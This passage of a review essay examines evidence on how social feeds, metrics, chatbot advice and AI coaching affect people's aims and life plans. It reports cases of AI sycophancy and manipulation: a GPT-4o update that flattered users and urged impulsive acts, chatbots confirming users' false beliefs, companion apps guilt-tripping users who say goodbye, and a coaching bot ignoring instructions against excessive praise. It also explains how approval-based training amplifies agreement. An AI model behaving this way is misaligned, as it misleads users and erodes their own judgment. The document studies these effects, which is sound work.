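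Gauthier and colleagues found that switching X's algorithm on or off had no significant effect on people's life satisfaction. This is weak evidence against Alice's story, because people in 2023 used X largely for news and entertainment, and a chronological feed still shows friends' posts. The students in Bursztyn and colleagues' survey who stayed on Instagram for fear of missing out are closer to Alice's situation. But their answers explain why they stayed on the platform and don't show that they gave up other projects because of what they saw there.

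Comparison can also encourage people to pursue a plan, as in Rawls's companion effect. Researchers could test both possibilities by hiding friends' party photos from a random half of users for a few months, then comparing the two groups' moods, spending on nights out and attendance at evening classes.

### When a number replaces an aim

Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, describes a couple on a long-planned holiday in Europe who refused to go to the opera and cancelled dinners with friends because they hadn't taken enough steps that day. Nguyen guesses that they never consciously decided that steps mattered more than friendship. They had a clear score for walking from their fitness trackers, but none for friendship.

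Nguyen calls this value capture. It happens when:

1. A person's values are rich, subtle or still forming.
2. Their surroundings offer a simplified version of a value, often a number.
3. They adopt that version as it stands, and it comes to dominate their reasoning in that part of life.

Someone might join Twitter to meet people and have fun, for example, and end up caring mostly about likes and followers. Learning apps provide numbers too. Suppose Alice's Spanish app counts how many days in a row she has completed a lesson. If she repeats the easiest lesson at midnight to protect a 100-day streak, she extends the streak without improving her Spanish.

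A person can use a metric without value capture. Alice could use her streak as a rough guide, ask herself every month whether she can follow a conversation better, and ignore the streak if she can't. Nguyen contrasts this with "application capture", in which a person still describes their aim in the old terms but judges their success by the metric. Alice would still say she wants to speak Spanish, but she would feel pleased or disappointed with each week according to her streak. Researchers who only asked her about her goals would find no change.

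Value capture can be entirely voluntary, and the metrics often work. People buy fitness trackers because they want a push to walk more, and they get one. Most people get their values from family or culture and then adapt them, and Nguyen doesn't object to that. But institutions design metrics to be easy to measure and the same for everyone, so a metric can't fit one person's circumstances. People who adopt it unchanged skip the work of deciding what they care about. Nguyen accepts that the benefits may sometimes outweigh this loss. A crude target may well serve Alice better than a vague intention that never gets her to open the book.

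Nguyen's main evidence comes from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied the *U.S. News & World Report* rankings of American law schools. Before the rankings, applicants often had to think about what they wanted, because schools had different missions, such as research, corporate law or social activism. Afterwards, the rankings dominated applicants' online discussions. Nguyen reports that most applicants seemed to care about rank for its own sake, though he agrees that some cared for the good reason that employers do.

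It is hard to separate these motives by reading what applicants write online. Nguyen also cites the United Nations' Human Development Index, which governments tried to climb although a higher rank brought no concrete reward. That makes a purely incentive-based explanation less likely, though prestige is a kind of reward. Neither case is a randomized experiment or involves a feed. They make it plausible that like counts come to replace people's own values, but they don't show how often this happens.

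### People who make things for feeds

For a musician, writer or video maker, a ranking system can affect the work at the centre of their life plan. In Gauthier and colleagues' recordings of X feeds from 2023, the median post in the algorithmic feed had 933 likes, compared with 40 in the chronological feed. Posts from entertainment accounts appeared about 21 percent more often in the algorithmic feed, and posts from news organizations 58 percent less often. A reporter who wanted readers on X therefore had some reason to post more like an entertainer, though the data don't show whether any reporters did.

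Different algorithms would give creators different reasons to adapt. In Barlacchi and colleagues' simulation of Last.fm, one algorithm brought new listeners to obscure music, while another left audiences almost unchanged. An unknown band would have more reason to keep its unusual sound under the first algorithm. But the simulation held the supply of music fixed, so it couldn't show whether bands would change what they play.

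Law schools are a documented case of adaptation to a ranking. A school that focused on poor local communities fell in the rankings, then lost donations and applicants. According to Espeland and Sauder, most schools have since given up their distinctive missions. Nguyen points out that administrators may have yielded to pressure without changing their own values.

The same distinction applies to individual creators. Suppose two songwriters both start putting the chorus first because listeners skip slow openings. One does it to pay the rent and still writes the long ballads she cares about, while the other now thinks that a song with few plays is a bad song. Their catalogues could look the same for a while, so you couldn't tell from a platform's records which of them has changed her aims. Adapting isn't always a loss, since learning what holds an audience is part of the craft.

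This happened to Nguyen in his own career, and he was able to reverse it. 99% Invisible's *The Score* recounts that he began judging his work by the rankings of philosophy journals because everyone around him talked that way. He grew so bored with his writing that he almost left philosophy. Then he ignored the rankings and wrote about what made him curious.

### Which links researchers have measured

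Between a feed and an abandoned life plan there are several links, and the evidence for them varies widely.

| Link | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Ranking algorithm to accounts followed and political opinions | Measured on X over seven weeks; small effects |
| Opinions that last after the algorithm is off | Inferred from two different groups of users |
| Suggested contacts to job moves | Measured on LinkedIn, in very large experiments |
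| Predicted ratings to stated liking | Measured in the laboratory, minutes after viewing |
| Recommendations to narrower consumption | Field experiments disagree; long-term results are simulated |
| Friends' posts to dissatisfaction to changed plans | Inferred |
| Metrics to changed aims | Observed with rankings; inferred for feeds |
| Ranking systems to what creators make | Observed in law schools; inferred for musicians, writers and video makers |
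| Any of these to dropping a plan the person would have kept | Inferred |

Evidence for the last link is missing partly because researchers have mostly studied other outcomes. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), a large field experiment with five ways of re-ranking feeds, measured ten main outcomes chosen in advance, including political polarization, mental health, news knowledge and engagement. To study life plans, researchers could ask people in January what they hope to do that year, randomly vary their feeds, and ask in December what they did and why. The reasons would matter because Alice might have dropped Spanish after thinking it over, or just let it lapse.

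## How far conversational AI sways personal decisions

A feed has no record of why Alice stopped studying, but if she talks it over with a chatbot, the transcript may contain her reasons, the advice she got and what she did next. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from December 2025 for ones that could lead people away from their own values. Sharma and McCain were at Anthropic, so the company was studying its own product.

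### What the transcripts contain

In their terms, a conversation disempowers someone to the extent that it distorts any of the following:

- **Beliefs about reality.** A chatbot might convince Alice that adults can't learn a language.
- **Value judgments.** It might tell her that ambition is vanity, and she might adopt that view although it isn't hers.
- **Actions.** She might send her teacher a message that the chatbot wrote, saying things she doesn't mean.

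A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, so Sharma and colleagues mostly rated "disempowerment potential", the risk of such a distortion. They counted it as severe if, for example, the chatbot confirmed a delusion or the user handed over decisions in many parts of life. Claude Opus 4.5 assigned the ratings, and more than 95 percent were within one level of a human's. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, and the researchers don't present their frequency figures as precise estimates.

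Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000. With moderate cases included, the rate for any kind was about 8 percent in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5 percent in those about health, and below 1 percent in those about software development, which made up some 40 percent of all use. The overall average therefore understates the risk for someone who asks about a breakup.

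Most users in these conversations wanted Claude's input. They asked it whether they were in the right or what to write, and accepted its answer. Claude seldom invented facts, and distorted users' view of reality mainly by agreeing with them. Some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written and immediately expressed regret, saying things like "it wasn't me".

Sharma and colleagues don't treat deference as harmful in itself. People can reasonably rely on experts, and those with GPS rarely need to navigate by the stars. But Sharma and colleagues make an exception for skills that people need to judge and act by their own values. Planning one's life is plausibly one of these skills, as Mill would have insisted.

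The researchers also looked for signs that a distortion had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or expressing regret. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018 percent, but no distorted value judgments. This is weak evidence that chatbots don't change people's values, because the method mostly detects harm that users recognize within the same conversation. Someone who has adopted a chatbot's values may see nothing to regret, much like Hill's deferential wife. Using the same method on a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, the researchers did find some distorted value judgments.

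Users in that second sample gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. Approval stayed above average when users had adopted a false belief, but fell well below average when there were signs of a distorted action or value judgment, since those signs often included regret. Low approval can therefore reveal harm that users have noticed, but not a false belief they still hold. The ratings also cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a less compliant reply.

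### Why training on approval can reward sycophancy

Developers can train on ratings like these, and a small bias in them can have a large effect. Suppose raters choose between two equally good replies, one of which agrees with the user, and pick the agreeing one 55 percent of the time. A reward model fitted to those choices scores agreement about 0.2 points higher. Reinforcement learning then enlarges the lead. With the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, the highest-scoring outcome is:

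odds of agreeing after training = odds before × e^(Δ/β)

Δ (delta) is the lead in points, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If Δ is 0.2 and β is 0.1, the odds of agreement grow about 7.4 times, so a chatbot that used to agree half the time would agree 88 percent of the time, even though raters only slightly preferred agreement.

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of such data can remove the problem. More comparisons of the same kind would only measure the raters' bias more precisely, but developers can ask raters a different question or add other rewards. The argument also needs better evidence from real training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback, notes that earlier studies were mostly observational and couldn't separate the effect of the learned reward from that of the training algorithm.

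OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its 25 April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened its primary reward signal, according to a statement quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that some testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users liked it in trials that compared versions. The company began withdrawing the update three days after its release. The episode fits the theory closely, but the evidence is a company's explanation of its own mistake rather than a controlled experiment.

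A better reward can weaken the incentive for sycophancy without reversing it. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. They then selected the answers rated highest by a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. This selection barely changed the share of disempowering answers.

### Whether people act on the advice

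Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, randomly assigned 2,302 people in the UK to talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 percent of those who had discussed a problem reported following the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5 percent of the hobby group. They followed high-stakes advice about as often as trivial advice. Their wellbeing was no better than the hobby group's.

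The 75.6 percent figure is the share of participants who reported following a chatbot's advice, not the share whose behaviour changed because of it. Everyone had talked to a chatbot, so there was no group without one to compare them with. If Alice asks a chatbot how to get back to Spanish and then opens her Spanish book, she has followed its advice, but she might have opened the book anyway.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how much to save, how to invest, or how much money to give a stranger. For each decision, people first said which way they were leaning. They then talked to an ordinary chatbot, to one told to be more sycophantic, or to nobody, and made their choice. The group that talked to nobody made it possible to isolate the effect of advice. If sycophancy pushes people further the way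 they already lean, those who lean opposite ways should end up further apart.

| Chatbot | Share of its arguments that supported the person's leaning | Gap between the choices of people leaning opposite ways (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.03 |
| Ordinary | 62% | 0.81 |
| More sycophantic | 77% | 1.00 |

The ordinary chatbot mostly argued for what people already favoured, yet it brought the two sides closer together. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann had asked for predictions, 82 percent expected the opposite. Participants probably learned from the facts and opposing arguments they did get, and discounted the flattery. They also answered more accurately when a question had a right answer. But flattery still affected them, since the more sycophantic chatbot had no significant effect on the gap between the two sides. People who rarely used AI moved less from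 their first leaning, perhaps because they hadn't learned to discount its praise.

Moving away from a first inclination isn't always an improvement. If Alice is inclined to continue with Spanish because it fits her plans, even-handed advice could weaken a good intention. In a career-reflection trial described in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), people who talked to a chatbot ended up less committed to their plans than people who wrote in a journal.

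*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) detected no effect of advice on how much people gave to charity. Some of the 572 participants served as advisers. The others decided how to split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity after talking to ChatGPT-5.5, a human adviser or nobody. They gave an average of £25.80, £28.30 and £30.40 respectively. None of the differences was statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out that the chatbot lowered donations by several pounds. People found the chatbot more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. It affirmed what they meant to do in 87 percent of conversations, compared with 47 percent for the humans.

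### How the results fit together

When Maier and colleagues asked the model directly how to split the £97, it gave everything to charity all 20 times. In conversation, it adapted to the people it was talking to and suggested an average of £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. A chatbot that adapts this way can get most people to follow its advice while changing few of their decisions, because it recommends roughly what they already wanted. That would explain why Luettgau and colleagues found that many people followed the advice, while Maier and colleagues found little change in people's decisions.

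The donation experiment could also have missed changes that cancelled out. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot moved people on the two sides by about equal amounts in opposite directions, so the average choice hardly changed. If ChatGPT similarly led generous people to give a little less and stingy people to give a little more, a comparison of average donations wouldn't show it.

Other experiments compare one chatbot with another. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who talked to the sycophantic model were 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship and rated themselves 25 percent more in the right. They also rated its replies 9 percent higher in quality. This is good evidence that a chatbot's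 style matters, but it doesn't show whether people would have been more willing to apologize without a chatbot. The researchers also measured only what people intended to do, so the results don't show whether they went on to apologize.

The influence of conversational AI probably also depends on the subject. A chatbot can help someone deciding how much to invest by supplying a fact they hadn't considered. But someone who has quarrelled with a friend gives the chatbot only one side of the story, and Cheng and colleagues found that a sycophantic model is less likely to mention the other side. Questions about life plans are often more like the quarrel, because the user chooses what to tell the chatbot. When Alice asks about her Spanish course on a bad evening, she may leave out that she was enjoying it a week ago.

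### When asking becomes a habit

Repeated advice from a chatbot may affect whom people turn to, even if each conversation changes little. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner et al., 2026) reports a three-week study of 1,364 people. Those who discussed personal matters with a sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among those who used a neutral one. They spent just as much time with other people. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to take a personal question to the chatbot as to friends and family.

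In a further experiment, 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6 percent chose to continue with the sycophantic one. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants liked the more sycophantic version slightly less. Both results make sense if people enjoy affirmation only up to a point and ordinary chatbots have already reached it.

People may also care more about being understood than about being agreed with. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026), 121 people chose among advisers for everyday dilemmas. Their most common choice, at 40 percent, was an adviser that reasoned from their own values but recommended the opposite of what those values seemed to favour. A chatbot that reasoned from what Alice cares about could therefore tell her to keep studying when she is tired in the evening without driving her away.

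Memory and personal data appear to add little to the influence of such advice. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, had 992 people seek relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. For one group the chatbot remembered earlier sessions, for another it had the results of a long questionnaire, and for a third it had neither. People felt closer to the chatbot and found it more useful as the days went by, but personalization made no difference to either trend. At first, it made people less willing to take the advice. Luettgau and colleagues found that personal information raised the share of people who followed advice, but only from 73.6 to 77.7 percent.

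After the five days, people whose chatbot either had a memory or had no personal information felt less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice. Those whose chatbot used the questionnaire felt about as comfortable asking friends and experts as before. Everyone in the study used a chatbot, so some of the decline may come from answering the same questions twice. If the decline is real, it could matter for long projects. For example, a chatbot given only Alice's complaints can't tell her that she is improving, as a teacher who has heard her speak can.

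### Chatbots with instructions to persuade

An ordinary assistant doesn't promote any particular outcome, which may be why it has so little effect on people's average choices. A chatbot that pushes everyone the same way can shift the average. In an experiment by Leib and colleagues, cited by Maier and colleagues, advice that encouraged dishonesty made people more dishonest, whether a human or an AI had written it.

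Personalization may not give AI its largest gains in persuasive power. Akbulut and colleagues summarize work by Hackenburg and colleagues on political issues, in which tailoring arguments to a person's background or opinions added little compared with using a larger model, training it further or giving it a better rhetorical strategy. Matz and colleagues, however, found that messages matched to people's personalities or politics were more persuasive and affected how much they would pay or donate. They tested single messages, while Hackenburg and colleagues tested conversations, in which a model can respond to what people tell it even without a profile.

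In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett found that AI advice on everyday moral dilemmas persuaded people as much as human advice, although they trusted the human advisers more. People seldom adopted advice that came with bad justifications. This is somewhat reassuring by Graff's standard of acting for good reasons, but a capable model can write a plausible justification for almost anything. The finding also doesn't address Mitchell and Douglas's worry about sound arguments presented when someone hasn't had time to think.

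### Companion apps that resist goodbyes

Companion apps offer a simulated friend or partner, and their makers have a commercial reason to prolong conversations. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) tested six of these apps by having a GPT model play the users. The model said goodbye after a short exchange, and coders checked the 1,200 replies for manipulation. Some companions implied that the user's departure would hurt them. Others pressed the user with questions or carried on as if the user hadn't said goodbye.

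Suppose Alice tells her AI companion that she has to go and study, and it replies that it will be lonely. The reply fits Noggle's account of manipulation because it invites guilt that the situation doesn't justify. If Alice feels that guilt, she may stay, even though she had just decided to do something else.

This test used software to play the users, so it shows what the apps write but not how people respond. The evidence on attachment is mixed. Akbulut and colleagues report that a trial by Kirk and colleagues found some effects on attachment when chatbots behaved as if they wanted a relationship. In Sharma and colleagues' transcripts, some users described Claude as a partner and were distressed by limits on conversation length. Signs of actual distortion were more common among attached users, but already isolated people may be more likely both to become attached and to follow bad advice.

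### What developers promise, and what has changed

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to use training and standing instructions to steer its models away from sycophancy, and to strengthen safeguards based on its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Under the Model Spec, models should not be sycophantic or encourage emotional reliance at the expense of users' ties with other people. According to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy*, the company also admitted that personal advice had not been a primary focus and said it would become a larger part of its safety work.

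In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model not to flatter people or foster reliance that they wouldn't endorse on reflection. By that test, Claude could write a user's work emails for years, but it should hesitate to do her Spanish exercises if she is trying to learn the language. The rule resembles Frankfurt's idea of second-order desires, which are desires about what to desire. Claude would have to infer these from what she types.

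Conlon and Schwardmann ran the broadest test of whether such efforts work, sending the same 60 opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including models that were current in September 2026. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and this imbalance showed no significant trend since 2024. The companies' models have at least not become steadily more sycophantic, as many critics feared they would. But the messages concerned economic decisions, so the test would not detect progress on problems such as delusions or emotional dependence.

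Among the user-rated conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, the share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, even within the riskiest subjects. The researchers can't say why. Models may have changed, users may have become more willing to discuss their troubles, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

Reducing sycophancy is technically possible. According to Stanford University (2026), Cheng and colleagues made a model more critical just by having it begin its reply with "wait a minute." Dan Jurafsky, one of the researchers, wants regulation and stricter standards. Companies would have some reason to resist, because a developer that chooses between versions based on user preference, as OpenAI did in April 2025, may well discard the more critical one.

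## AI coaching for careers and personal goals

Designers intend coaching chatbots to help people choose goals and keep to them for weeks or longer, whereas people who ask a chatbot about a quarrel or a donation usually want help with only that matter. Alice might use a coaching chatbot to work out whether her vague idea of a job abroad is worth pursuing.

### A chatbot against a written form

Serena Soh and colleagues tested a four-day career programme on young Americans. On the first day, participants identified the career goal that best fitted their interests, values and skills. They then picked an obstacle and a strategy for dealing with it, turned the strategy into three steps with dates, and imagined their future selves and the people who could support them. About half, chosen at random, did this in conversation with GPT-4o, while the others answered nearly identical questions in an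 online form. Everyone filled in daily surveys, a longer questionnaire before and after the programme, and another a month later.

Soh and colleagues ran the programme twice, first with 165 students and then with 277 people matched to the US census, of whom 224 finished. Day by day, it seemed to work in both formats. By the end of the larger study, however, the two groups differed. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* gives these standardized effects:

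| Outcome | Chatbot group compared with form group |
|---|---|
| Exploring their choices in depth | −0.08 |
| Identifying with their commitments | −0.07 |
| Committing to a career | −0.07 |
| Making commitments in general | −0.05 |
| Doubt about their career | +0.04 |
| Sense of purpose and meaning | −0.08 |
| Flexibility about their career | +0.06 |
| Exploring a wide range of careers, one month later | +0.13 |

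By the usual rules of thumb, all of these effects are small, and most are very small. They are still surprising because users of such chatbots typically report deeper reflection, and the chatbot group wrote about as much as the other group, roughly 1,400 words per person.

Soh and colleagues suggested that people feel more ownership of their reflections when they write alone than when they respond to an agent. But they measured only the outcomes and didn't examine the conversations.

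### What the chatbot did in 17,930 messages

In September 2026, Subigya Nepal, Soh and others published an audit of every message from both studies. Two people independently labeled a sample of 200 messages for what the chatbot did, such as praising, advising or asking for a decision, and for how participants talked about their plans. Language models whose labels agreed well with the human ones did the rest.

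The chatbot's system prompt gave it standing instructions, and it mostly followed the ones that are easy to check. In the larger study, for example, 72 percent of its replies kept to a two-sentence limit. Instructions about manner had much less effect. The prompt told it not to be "overly agreeable", but it praised people in 52 percent of its messages, or about a third if brief remarks such as "Great" don't count. The prompt also told it to ask gently challenging questions, but it challenged people in only 1.2 percent of its messages, compared with 1.1 percent in the student study, where the prompt never mentioned challenge.

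The chatbot also kept asking people to settle on a goal, an obstacle or a step, about ten times per person in the larger study. Nearly half of these requests came with praise in the same message. In about 15 percent of cases, the person answered without deciding, by combining the options or saying they didn't know, and the chatbot almost always asked again. People made a commitment after just over half of these second requests, but worded it less firmly than their other commitments (3.8 versus about 4.3 on a five-point scale of certainty). The form asked for each decision once and accepted whatever the person typed.

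Nepal and colleagues then tested whether people who had received more of a given behaviour ended the study differently. Only one of the 32 tests held up after correction for the number of tests. People who received one standard deviation more requests to decide than average ended up about a quarter of a standard deviation more doubtful, after adjusting for age, gender and initial doubt. Praise did not predict any of the outcomes. People who received more of it reported more doubt, but they had also been more doubtful at the start.

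These links are observational, and because the chatbot asked again when someone hesitated, indecision could have caused both the extra requests and the later doubt. Among the students, the link between requests and doubt was weaker and not significant. Nepal and colleagues had predicted that people who were pressed more would leave more career options open and feel more torn by other people's advice, but neither prediction was correct. Pressure doesn't explain the weaker commitment either, since people who got more requests reported, if anything, slightly more commitment. An experiment that randomly varied whether the chatbot could ask twice could test whether pressing people causes doubt.

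The result for praise doesn't show that sycophancy in general is harmless. Everyone received some praise, in 24 to 73 percent of messages depending on the person, so the data can't show what happens without any. The coders also couldn't judge whether the chatbot had endorsed a bad career choice, which would be more worrying than praise.

### Whether weaker commitment is a loss

The programme was meant to help people explore careers and then commit to one, so by that standard the chatbot did slightly worse than the form. Its users were not necessarily worse off, because a life plan is supposed to be open to revision. A little doubt might help a woman who trained as a pharmacist because her father wanted her to. Soh and colleagues reported the greater flexibility without calling it good or bad.

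The wider exploration a month later is the best evidence of a benefit. Participants in the larger study were 25 on average, and some people that age have settled on a career too early and would benefit from considering others. Even the lower sense of purpose might be temporary, since reconsidering a career is unsettling.

The evidence for a loss seems a little stronger. Someone who becomes less sure of a plan without finding anything wrong with it loses some of the benefit of having one. The surgeon in training who switched to teaching biology, by contrast, had learned something about surgery that counted against it. If the chatbot had made people less sure of their plans by giving them something new to think about, we would expect them to have explored their choices in more depth. They explored them in slightly less depth, and more than half of them got no challenging messages in four days.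 They may have thought of good reasons for doubt themselves, but the chatbot gave them few.

Effects this small shouldn't alarm anyone who has talked to a chatbot about their career, but Nepal and colleagues argue that they matter because so many people use such tools. To find out whether they do, researchers could ask people whose commitment had weakened why it did, and check a year later whether they had found work they wanted.

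### Feeling answerable to a chatbot

Chatbots did better in a trial published in March 2026. Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026), in *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, randomly assigned 517 employed adults in the UK and US to set three goals for the coming month in one of three ways. One group talked for about 22 minutes with "Leon", a career coach built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. Another answered five written questions on much the same topics. The third just typed in their goals. Two weeks later, the 323 people who had completed both sessions and passed the attention checks rated their progress on a seven-point scale.

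The Leon group averaged 3.45, the questionnaire group 3.34 and the group without support 3.02. The difference between Leon and no support was statistically significant, at 0.33 standard deviations. The difference between Leon and the questionnaire was only 0.08 standard deviations and could easily be due to chance. The questionnaire's advantage over no support fell just short of statistical significance.

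Leon did differ from the questionnaire in how accountable people felt for their goals. Schimpf and colleagues measured this straight after the goal-setting session and used it to split the difference in progress into two parts:

difference in progress = direct effect + (effect of Leon on accountability × effect of accountability on progress)

0.11 ≈ −0.03 + (0.51 × 0.29)

Talking to Leon raised felt accountability by about half a point, and each extra point of accountability was associated with 0.29 points more progress. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of about 0.15 points, which is statistically significant and accounts for all of Leon's small lead over the questionnaire. One explanation is that people respond socially to machines that talk with them, so Leon's questions and the prospect of a later check-in felt a little like a promise to another person.

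The calculation may explain a lead that doesn't exist, since the 0.11 difference isn't statistically significant. The researchers randomized the coach but not how accountable people felt, and conscientious people may both feel more accountable and get more done. Participants also reported their own progress.

The trial also measured whether people's goals were their own, using "self-concordance", the extent to which people pursue a goal because they enjoy or value it rather than because of guilt or outside pressure. Self-concordance was no higher with Leon than in either of the other groups. But about 40 percent of the goals set with Leon had nothing to do with careers, compared with 13 percent without support and 11 percent with the questionnaire. Leon's designers had instructed it to follow people's own priorities if they resisted the career framing. Within the Leon group, people with at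 least one non-career goal had higher self-concordance, although this was an exploratory comparison between people who had chosen different goals.

The results of the Leon and career programme trials are compatible. The trials used different models and measured different things, and a person can make progress on this month's goals while becoming less sure of their career. People's expectation that a coach will ask about their goals may also explain both results, though neither trial tested this directly. If Alice has decided to study Spanish on Tuesdays, expecting the coach to ask about it could get her to do it, but if she is still wondering whether to learn Spanish at all, it could push her into an answer she doesn't believe.

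### Turning a wish into a plan

Coaches also help people word their goals. Research on goal setting suggests that specific, difficult but attainable goals work better than vague ones. People are more likely to act if they form an "implementation intention", a plan that ties an action to a cue. For example, someone who wants to speak Spanish might plan, "When I finish the dishes on Tuesday, I will do one lesson."

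Schimpf, Maier and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots*, tested which chatbot features help with this. They randomly assigned 543 people to five versions. The simplest asked two fixed questions, and another used a script to lead people through the steps. The other three added suggestions written by a language model, feedback on what the person had written, or both. The scripted guidance helped, and feedback improved people's goals and plans further. Suggestions had no effect on the main outcomes. People may do better when a chatbot points out that their plan lacks a time or place than when it offers examples.

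None of the versions made people more committed to their goals or more inclined to act on them, and people may not much want a goal even when it is well worded.

Wang and Liu (2025), in *Your plan may succeed, but what about failure?*, interviewed 14 people, aged from 20 to over 80, as they used ChatGPT to plan something long-term. One was preparing to make films, and an 81-year-old wanted to learn more about how the world works. Several found it easier to start once ChatGPT had broken a large goal into small steps, and one said that being asked why she felt anxious made her think about it herself. But the plans were often generic or too idealistic. One traveller was landing at night, but ChatGPT planned his arrival as if it were daytime. Very detailed plans made another person anxious, and a third would have believed the advice more if it had come with fewer compliments.

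The study's set-up may explain some of the generic advice, because the researchers had switched off ChatGPT's memory and many participants used ready-made prompts. The sessions lasted about two hours, so participants could not report whether their plans lasted a month. The paper's title comes from a gap that participants noticed, as they wanted plans that allowed for failure. For Alice, a plan that explained what to do after missing three lessons might be more useful than a perfect timetable.

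*Yepa* is a conversational AI system for students at risk of not going on to work or training. It uses their accounts of what they have done to map what they have learned. *Supporting Reflexivity, Confidence Building, and Career Orientation through Educational Science-Grounded AI*, an exploratory study of Yepa, suggests that the system's value depends more on whether the school supports it and properly builds it into the teaching than on sophisticated technology.

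### Talking to a future self

Some researchers have built chatbots that play an older version of the user, hoping to strengthen "future self-continuity", the feeling of being connected to the person one will become. People who feel it more strongly tend to save more and do better in their studies.

In *Future You* (Albrecht, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), 92 people spent about seven minutes with either a neutral voice chatbot or a simulated future self, which appeared as text, a voice, or an aged, talking image of their own face. All three versions of the future self increased people's sense of continuity with their future selves, well-being, and motivation more than the neutral chatbot. The three formats didn't differ significantly, but the groups were too small to detect anything but a large difference. *Future You* also describes earlier work such as *Letters from Future Self*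 (2025), in which exchanging letters with a simulated future self engaged people more than a reflection exercise done by hand.

In *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) simulated future selves who had made different choices, rather than assuming that each user has one future. They asked 192 Americans aged 18 to 28 to describe a decision they were facing between two options, A and B. Some participants then talked to a self from 30 years ahead who had chosen A, some to one who had chosen B, and some to both. A fourth group talked to both and to a third self, who had chosen an option C that the system invented from the participant's goals and values. For someone torn between medicine and engineering, C might be a professorship in bioengineering. A control group thought the decision over as they normally would.

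| Future selves | Change measured | With future selves | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | Switched to A | 18.4% | 8.1% |
| B only | Switched to B | 15.4% | 5.3% |
| A and B | Switched to either | 34.2% | 10.8% |
| A, B and C | Chose a new option | 20.0% | 2.7% |

The first two differences are not statistically significant by the usual standard, although the paper's abstract calls them significant. The other two are, but each group had only about 40 people, so the last row compares eight people with one. Participants also reported only what they intended to do, minutes after the conversation.

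Poonsiriwong and colleagues conclude that such simulations can expand human choice. The eight people did consider something new, but the control group received no third option, so we can't tell whether the talking future self mattered. A line of text suggesting bioengineering might have had the same effect. The control group's sense of connection to their future selves also increased about as much as the other groups' did, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from simply thinking about the future.

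These conversations can't solve L. A. Paul's problem that people don't know what a transformative choice will be like for them. A language model wrote each future self's memories, and the researchers designed them to show how the choice could turn out well. Someone who talks to both selves therefore hears two positive accounts of invented experiences from characters with their own face. That may still help a person notice what appeals to them, but it is weak evidence about whether they would enjoy being a doctor.

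The method could also be abused. Poonsiriwong and colleagues imagine a careers app that has a deal with certain employers and gives their jobs the most vivid future selves. Users would find this hard to notice because the advice would come in their own voice.

### Rules for designers

Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reflective Agency*, propose the Reflective Agency Framework, a set of five principles for AI tools that help people reflect. They derive them from Aristotle's ethics and from phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience:

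- **Internal Origination.** The user starts the reflection and decides what it means.
- **Calibrated Responsiveness.** The tool gives more help when the user needs it and otherwise steps back.
- **Reflective Ambiguity.** It leaves room for several interpretations.
- **Transparency of Mediation.** Users can see how it reached its suggestions.
- **Self-Continuity and Ethical Flourishing.** It supports growth over time in line with the user's values, and encourages critical thinking as well as comfort.

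Kim and colleagues compared the principles with six journaling apps and surveyed 20 users. Sixteen wanted to start their reflections by themselves always or most of the time. Thirteen disagreed that an entry rephrased by AI would still reflect their own thoughts. Fifteen found it very helpful when AI expanded on an entry, for example with a question, but only ten found summaries very helpful. These preferences come from a few people and don't show which designs help anyone reach a goal or choose a better one.

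The trials support a partly different list of rules:

| Rule | Evidence | Closest principle |
|---|---|---|
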